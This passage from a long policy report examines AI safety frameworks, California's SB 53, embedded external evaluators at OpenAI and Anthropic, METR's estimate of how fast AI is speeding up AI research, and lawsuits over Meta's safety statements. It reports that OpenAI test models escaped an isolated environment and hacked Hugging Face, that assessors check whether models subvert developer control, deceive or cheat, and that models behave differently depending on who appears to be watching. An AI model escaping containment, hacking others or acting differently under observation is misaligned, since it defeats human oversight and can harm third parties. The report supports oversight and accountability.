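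But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability. It relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. It was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked autonomy even though it had no robust test for it.

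The evidence that OpenAI complied is weak even under its own interpretation, and a breach looks likely under the Midas Project's. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of Codex models only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not prevent harm well enough for a safeguards report. It could still argue that the model's training and other protections met the standard. The system card also doesn't include the number of staff who used the model, although OpenAI described a "large-scale monitoring system" that covered internal use of Codex.

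### What California would have to prove

The good-faith defence in SB 53 covers misleading statements but not a company's failure to follow its own framework, which the law lists as a separate violation. If OpenAI sincerely believed its reading of the framework, the defence could protect it from a penalty for saying it had complied, but not necessarily from one for breaking the framework. A court would still have to decide what the framework required, and the size of any penalty would depend on how serious the violation was.

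To show that OpenAI broke the law, the state would also have to establish which document the company was using to comply with SB 53 on the day of the release. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, far above the law's thresholds. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose definition of losing control of a model closely follows the wording of SB 53.

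In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When Nolan wrote about the dispute again in July, she reported no official finding or penalty. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

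### How companies have rewritten their frameworks

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex grew partly out of a change OpenAI made to its safety framework in April 2025. The original framework, from December 2023, had a category called "Model Autonomy", which OpenAI split into three parts. AI self-improvement became one of the dangers that the company tests for and ties to safeguards. Long-range autonomy and a model's ability to copy itself and survive became research topics, because OpenAI thought it did not yet understand those threats well enough. Ten months later, by OpenAI's account, an important safeguard depended on long-range autonomy, and the company still had no robust test for it.

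In the same rewrite, OpenAI removed the risk of AI persuasion from the framework, choosing to handle it through rules such as its ban on political campaigning. It also dropped the two lowest danger levels, "low" and "medium", because they had played no part in practice. The 2025 version lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI argues that the rival's model would already have raised the risk to the world, which would limit what its own safeguards could achieve. It promised to announce any such reduction and to remain more protective than the rival.

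The Future of Life Institute found that competition had weakened frameworks across the industry. In its July 2026 review, it reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, and that some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did. Anthropic and OpenAI had recently said they supported having the option to slow or pause development, but only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms all could verify.

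The companies have a reasonable argument that a pause by one careful developer may achieve little if the others carry on. But the change makes the promise much harder to test. When a company promises to stop at a certain threshold, outsiders can ask whether it reached the threshold and stopped. A company that promises to stop only when its rivals do can continue past the threshold without breaking its promise.

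The institute is not a neutral judge, because it has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and several of its seven reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Mistral, which received the lowest overall grade, told Axios that the review penalised companies that let customers run and adapt their models. The institute also recorded improvements. For example, Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company.

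SB 53 allows all these changes. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. A company that expects to break a promise can therefore weaken it first. The law may even encourage companies to weaken their promises, because a precise promise is easier to enforce than a vague one.

### Why the version matters

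OpenAI has said it will add the autonomy condition to its list of required safeguards. If it does, someone who compares the new framework with the February system card will find no conflict between them. To judge the release fairly, they would need the version of 15 April 2025, which is easier to identify because it has a date, a version number and a list of changes. SB 53 requires companies to publish their current frameworks but not to keep old ones online, so checkers should save a copy of the current framework whenever a company releases a model.

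The system card's note also shows how a company can change the meaning of a rule without changing its text. OpenAI presented the note as an explanation of what it had always meant. The 30-day rule applied only if the note was a material change, in which case OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and a justification by early March. A checker would have to compare the note with the old text to decide whether it was a material change.

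### An incident the law left out

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines narrowly, to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

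| Incidents that developers must report | How the July incident compares |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, causing death or injury | No known death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk results in actual harm | No known harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
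| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception | Open to argument |

The law's exclusion applies only to the last row and only to tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI could still argue that breaking through a software flaw is not deception, or that the incident did not materially increase catastrophic risk. The law did not clearly cover the incident mainly because most of the definition requires serious harm. Legislators narrowed the definition late in the process by limiting some categories to incidents that actually hurt someone.

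Even if OpenAI had been required to report the incident, the public might not have learned of it. California keeps incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymous summaries, beginning in 2027. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Other developers may have had no such incidents, or may not have disclosed them.

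Other officials did respond, in a multistate letter to OpenAI dated 4 August on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They wrote that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated.

### When does OpenAI have to stop?

The July incident also revived the argument over OpenAI's framework. Johnston argued that models that reportedly hacked for days without help clearly had long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). If so, OpenAI needed the safeguards against misalignment even under its own reading of the framework. The models in the July incident were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the incident does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

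Several experts also told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Johnston conceded that the flaws in the July incident might not have been severe enough for the first test. The incident looks closer to the second, but OpenAI could dispute that the attack was new or that Hugging Face was well defended. When Nolan asked whether the models had reached Critical, OpenAI said only that it was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report.

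On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the July incident. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI had rated earlier models, including one of those involved in July, only as High. The company paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training, and could interrupt it. This monitoring went further than the after-the-fact checks OpenAI had described in February.

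OpenAI continued some work on Astra. It kept its promise if the stricter rules were the Critical safeguards that its framework required it to specify first, but the announcement left this unclear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described further work on containing and monitoring models throughout training. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it prepared another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

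### OpenAI's proposal to amend the law

Later in August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger security standards throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI said its new safeguards had come at "great cost" and delayed its research.

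Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around OpenAI by raising costs for smaller rivals. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, warning Newsom that young companies often could not afford to comply. The objection is weaker if the new duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as the framework rules do now. Those companies could probably afford the monitoring, though smaller ones would have reason to worry if California later lowered the threshold.

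Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law was strong but the work was not finished. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar approaches, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). OpenAI's proposal would make a developer more likely to notice when a model breaks into another company's systems. But the developer could still choose not to disclose many of those break-ins unless California also widens its definition of a critical safety incident.

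## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI offered to let outsiders look for such problems inside their companies. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. He promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to a company's internal systems and staff, so that outsiders could verify a slowdown. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the evaluators would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026).

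Both men called this "employee-like access". Employees can usually read internal messages, question colleagues and follow up a lead without asking permission, so it makes sense to check whether the companies let outside evaluators do the same.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Later in September, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that the principles give the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. One is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models and also works inside Anthropic. Two others, Apollo Research and Transluce, set out their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment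 Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will assess | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether their reasoning would give them away | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; training data, test results and flagged behaviour; some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that OpenAI can find and fix faults | The models' internal workings, through Goodfire's own software |
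| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning that the company's own checks may have missed | Samples of saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

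Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. Goodfire will also publish some findings, but it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may make the models safer without giving the public much of a check on the company.

These terms are better than the ones OpenAI described a year earlier. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved assessors' publications, and a contract excerpt classed results from unreleased models as confidential. Transluce now has editorial control of its report. OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo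 can then explain how the gaps affect its conclusions.

One restriction from 2025 remains. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, although the full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Evidence that an internal model deceived its testers, for example, would reach the committee but not the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release.

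### How far short of an employee's access?

Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and also approves each person Transluce sends. Transluce has promised to report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Apollo can talk freely only to OpenAI employees on a pre-approved list. If another employee approaches Apollo's staff, they must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Checking what employees say protects OpenAI from gossip and errors. The approval rule is harder to defend, because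 an employee who isn't on the list could not report something awkward without the company first knowing about the conversation.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Interviews and internal messages are much more likely than documents chosen for a fixed set of questions to reveal problems that an assessor did not know to ask about.

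OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The lack of agreed standards is a fair reason to begin with a small pilot, but it does not answer the critics, who were comparing the programme with Altman's own words. At least one relevant standard also exists. An association called the AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions.

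OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its White House pledge, which did not specify how much access to give. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise and that OpenAI appears to be backing away from that promise. OpenAI has not yet given outside evaluators employee-like access, though it could still catch up. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment with "broader and deeper" access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

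The limits may already affect the findings. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers had warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive conclusion. If so, a report of no subversion would not be evidence that there was none.

### METR's place at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk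 analysis.

Anthropic said that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It would instead show that material to evaluators, who would publish evidence and "reasoned conclusions". It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face.

In his September essay, Amodei reserved the right to redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. The "proprietary" category deserves the most scrutiny because it could cover nearly everything about how a company trains its models.

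Even so, METR had far less to work with in an earlier assessment. For a summary published on 1 September, METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1, relying mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR could run its own tests for ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text before METR approved the final version.

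### METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving

The most important product of METR's access so far is its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to know how much AI is speeding up the development of new AI. If the effect is large and growing, models could become more dangerous faster than companies can learn to control them.

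METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The work took about 27 person-weeks, slightly more than the 23 that NCC Group spent reviewing WhatsApp's Private Processing. It began a month before Amodei's pledge, so the programme announced in October is only partly responsible for it.

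METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
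|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain.

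An outsider could not have made the main estimate, because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the public models alone are still consistent with Anthropic having made one jump and then continued at its old pace. The internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

### What the August risk report left out

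On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold in the company's safety framework.

In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading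 indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was not false, since it matched Anthropic's central estimate. But that estimate, 1.97, is only 1.5 per cent below the threshold of two, and such estimates are uncertain by far more than that. By leaving out its uncertainty, Anthropic made the acceleration look more safely below the threshold than its staff believed it was. Nobody could have discovered this from the public report alone.

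### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives two conditions for the threshold. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from extra computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

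That is a reasonable reading, but the public numbers are not enough to show whether it is correct. Two is well inside the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also used a different baseline from Anthropic's policy. Its comparison understates the acceleration relevant to the policy if AI was already speeding up research in 2025, and overstates it if Anthropic had an unusually fast stretch before AI helped much.

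In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before offering shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its July models had crossed it.

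### Reading a report with the evidence removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's two reports, a broader right than the three categories in Amodei's essay would allow. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative about acceleration. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

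Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep other AI developers from speeding up. This makes sense, since a detailed account of what makes research faster would help others do the same. But that account would also be worth money to a competitor, so readers cannot tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for business. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

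Readers can still examine the index and see how much the answer changes with the method of analysis. Cotra says the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are missing, and Mowshowitz says the analysis of what might slow it down is missing too. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have read it differently, and readers cannot judge whether METR chose the best interpretation.

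Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company reserving the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". The November reports suggest he is too pessimistic, because METR published its main conclusions and its criticism of the August report. But they support a narrower worry, that the public has to trust the evaluator on the most contested parts.

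A second reader could help without exposing the evidence to competitors. Under Transluce's arrangement, a board committee already receives the full report, but it is a committee of the organisation under review. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the unredacted assessment. Congress would be more independent, but it would need staff who could understand the evidence and keep it secret.

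### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays

METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. These arrangements avoid one weakness of Facebook's privacy assessments, which Facebook paid for. Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially.

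The companies still choose their evaluators and can remove them. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a few days after Amodei's essay, that METR is not a meaningful check because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank supervisor answers to the regulator, and the bank cannot end the arrangement over a report it dislikes.

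Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Working inside a company could strengthen such ties. Edwards called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that evaluators come to see the company as its staff do.

METR's finding that Anthropic has accelerated is weak evidence against this concern, because Amodei had already warned in September about AI building AI. METR's review of the August report is a better test. In it, METR said publicly that Anthropic should have described its own risks more frankly, in the same week that the company was updating investors on the same threshold. But this was only one criticism, and Anthropic stayed on good terms with METR throughout, so it is still unknown how either would behave if a finding threatened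 a product launch.

### Can the evaluators keep up?

METR published its view of Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, just over 16 weeks later. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old rate, it made roughly as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in seven months. A review this late cannot influence the decision to build or use a model, though it can still correct the public account of it. Giving evaluators continuing access could shorten the delay if they can also publish quickly.

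Staffing is another limit. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. Six people cannot cover every role at an AI company. They can answer a few well-chosen questions, as METR did, so it matters who chooses the questions.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) calls talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also seldom make standardised safety claims that an evaluator could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that researchers can develop shared standards by debating it. Redaction makes that harder, even when the evaluator is competent and honest.

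Working inside a company could distort some tests. In August, Transluce found that models behaved differently depending on who they appeared to be talking to, Krywko reports. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person was presented as an AI company employee. An embedded evaluator who uses a staff account may therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field does not really know how to solve this problem.

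## Lawsuits over safety statements by Meta and OpenAI

Evaluators inside an AI company see what the company agrees to show them. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over emails, experiments and research, and lawyers can question its executives under oath. In 2026 a trial in New Mexico revealed some of what Meta's staff had known about risks to teenagers while its executives made public statements about safety. States have since sued OpenAI under similar laws.

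### What makes a statement deceptive

The FTC set out the usual test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that would affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. States have their own laws against deception. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act bans misleading statements about goods and services, with fines of up to $5,000 per violation, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026). The state has to show that the company made the statement knowingly.

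An accurate statement can still mislead people by leaving something out. Suppose a company says it has a tool that stops adults from messaging teenagers, but knows the tool fails half the time. The tool exists, but most parents would assume it usually works. General claims, such as "we care deeply about safety", are much harder to challenge because no fact would disprove them.

A company must also have evidence for a factual claim before making it, a requirement called substantiation. How much evidence it needs depends partly on what would happen if the claim were false. If a company says that tests support its claim, it must have those tests. A regulator can therefore win by showing that the company had too little evidence to say a safety feature worked, without proving that the feature fails. TikTok, for example, said an internal review had confirmed that its teenage safety features were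 "working as intended". An investigator could demand the review and check whether it supports that statement.

Promises about the future are harder to challenge, because breaking a promise does not prove that it was deceptive when the company made it. The challenger usually has to show that the company never intended to keep the promise or had no reasonable basis for expecting to. OpenAI's failure to release Media Manager on time would not be enough, but emails from May 2024 showing that nobody planned to build it would be much stronger evidence. Zuckerberg's statement that Facebook had stopped recommending political groups, by contrast, described the present and was false when he made it. Pre-deployment claims are therefore among the hardest to challenge under deception law. They become easier to challenge once the company has released the product and says that it works.

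### The undercover accounts and Meta's internal research

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. State agents had posed as children online and recorded the sexual solicitations they received and how Meta responded, according to Newsday (2026). NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) reported that child abusers flooded a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl with images and solicitations. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* reported that Meta also failed to disable a decoy account in which a fictional mother offered her 13-year-old daughter for trafficking.

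Like other test accounts, these decoys could not show how often the same thing happens to real children. Meta's own research could help answer that because the company can count events across all its users. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes several internal documents.

| Internal document | What Meta's staff wrote | What the quoted passage leaves open |
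|---|---|---|
| Study of inappropriate contact with children on Instagram, June 2019 | "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens" | How often Instagram recommended teenagers to other adults |
| Staff chat, October 2020 | The "People You May Know" feature caused 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules | How the employee arrived at the figure |
| "Late Night Use", August 2022 | In one week, 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram showed behaviour associated with problematic use | Whether Instagram caused the behaviour |
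| Research presentation, June 2023 | "Teens have worse integrity experiences than adults" | How much worse, and in what ways |

The 2019 figure is alarming, but it is hard to interpret without the rate for other adults. If Instagram recommended teenagers to all adults at the same rate, it was doing nothing to keep them away from suspected abusers. If the rate for other adults was much lower, its software was actively matching suspected abusers with teenagers. Either way, the documents matter to a deception case because they show what the company knew when it made its safety statements.

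Jurors also heard from Meta executives, engineers and former employees. Two of the researchers behind the 2025 Instagram test, Arturo Béjar and Damon McCoy, testified, and the test came up at the trial. Newsday reports that the jury considered specific statements about safety by Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety.

On 24 March 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, the jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements. It also found that the company had unfairly exploited children's vulnerability and inexperience, an "unconscionable" practice under the law.

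### Counting 75,000 violations

The jury awarded the state $375 million. Some reports said Meta had broken the law 37,500 times and others said 75,000. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court gives the official count as 75,000, citing an order that corrected the verdict form two days after the verdict. The smaller number is the count for each of the two claims, as MLex explained:

37,500 × 2 claims × $5,000 = $375 million

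Only half of the award, $187.5 million, was therefore for misleading statements. The other half was for unconscionable practices.

The 37,500 figure is the number of teenagers, not of false statements. The judge had told jurors to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would not have used them if it had. The state had asked for the maximum fine for every teenage user on both claims, which came to about $2.1 billion based on its estimate of 208,700 users.

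Nobody had measured how many teenagers would have stayed away. One juror, Linda Payton, told reporters that the jury had compromised on the number but thought each child was worth the maximum fine. According to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026), 37,500 is a quarter of New Mexico's teenagers, which implies a total of 150,000, well below the state's estimate of teenage users. Second accounts and adults who gave a false age might explain the gap. The $375 million is thus a rough judgement about the seriousness of Meta's conduct rather than a measure of harm.

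In September 2026 a jury in another New Mexico case against Meta found that the company had lied wilfully on 26 occasions, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The subjects included data privacy, hate speech and Facebook's outside investigation of app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. This kind of finding is more useful for checking a company's claims because it concerns particular statements.

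In October a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion, according to AP's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). The number of statements did not keep the penalty down. If the judge used the same maximum of $5,000 per violation, the sum represents five million violations, more than twice the state's population. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that Meta has a strong basis for seeking a reduction on appeal.

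### Had Meta disclosed the risks?

At the first trial, Meta's lawyers said that the company disclosed risks and worked to remove harmful material, while admitting that some got through. Meta lawyer Kevin Huff told jurors that the company invested in safety because it was right and good for business. Disclosing the risks is a serious defence to a deception claim, since a company that openly admits its protections are imperfect has not promised perfect safety. The strength of this defence depends on whether users saw the admissions and whether the admissions were complete.

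Meta's main disclosures are its Community Standards Enforcement Reports, which estimate how common rule-breaking material is on its platforms. Judge Bryan Biedscheid found them inadequate. Meta's home page had no direct link to them, and users of the app had to go through a menu and a help page to reach them. A witness for the state, Nathaniel Lubin, testified that the reports reflected Meta's ability to detect problems rather than how common the problems were. The reports also cover only violations of Meta's own rules, so they would not count dieting posts that the rules allow, however many a teenager saw.

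The public could read these reports for years without learning what was in the internal documents. Meta had published safety figures, but parents could not use them to answer the questions they were likely to have, such as how often Instagram recommended children to adults who might abuse them.

### The public-nuisance ruling

In May 2026 Biedscheid held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean air or safe streets. Unlike the first claim, this one did not require proof of a false statement. On 6 August he ruled that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of a mental health crisis among New Mexico's young people, and that poor disclosure of the risks had contributed.

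Meta's experts had testified that research does not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. The judge preferred the state's experts, one of whom estimated that a tenth of New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. That estimate relied heavily on a 2023 survey of students. The expert adjusted for other factors in the data, but such a survey cannot easily rule out that unhappiness leads teenagers to use social media more. The verdict on misleading statements does not depend on this dispute, because a company can mislead people about a risk even if no one knows exactly how large it is.

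Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state had proposed a 15-year programme, but he limited it to five years and reduced the amount because other social media companies shared responsibility. The jury's award brought the total to $942 million.

He also ordered Meta to change Facebook and Instagram in New Mexico for five years. Outsiders could use test accounts to check some of the changes, such as the requirements that Meta prevent unconnected adults from messaging anyone under 18 and stop most notifications to teenagers overnight and during school hours. During the five years, Meta may not weaken or withdraw the required protections without the agreement of the state or the court.

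Other orders will be much harder to check. Meta must improve its rate of detecting new child-abuse images by at least 5 per cent over the five years. If it now detects 40 per cent of them, that could mean reaching 42 per cent (5 per cent more) or 45 per cent (five percentage points more). Calculating the rate also requires an estimate of how many images Meta misses, which its detection software cannot count. The order does not specify a method, and Meta will report the figures itself.

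Judge Biedscheid refused New Mexico's request for an independent monitor because the state had not specified what the monitor would measure or what standard Meta would have to meet. He compared the proposal to letting a pollution inspector choose both the pollutants and their legal limits. Instead, Meta must file public compliance reports with the court every June and December. If Meta does not comply, the state can ask for further orders or penalties. The judge can still appoint a monitor for a requirement that causes repeated disputes.

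He also ordered Meta to keep its data programmes for researchers open and to let university oversight boards, not Meta, decide who qualifies and which methods are acceptable. This would remove one of the main weaknesses of researcher access, although Meta would still supply the data.

Meta said after both decisions that it would appeal. According to AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), Meta can ask to delay payment until a higher court rules, but would owe interest if it lost. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period stops running during the appeal. This would probably also postpone the first compliance report, which is otherwise due by 31 December 2026. Section 230 is a likely issue in the appeal. Biedscheid held that this law did not protect Meta because the case concerned the design of its platforms and not what users posted.

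### Meta's settlement with 47 states

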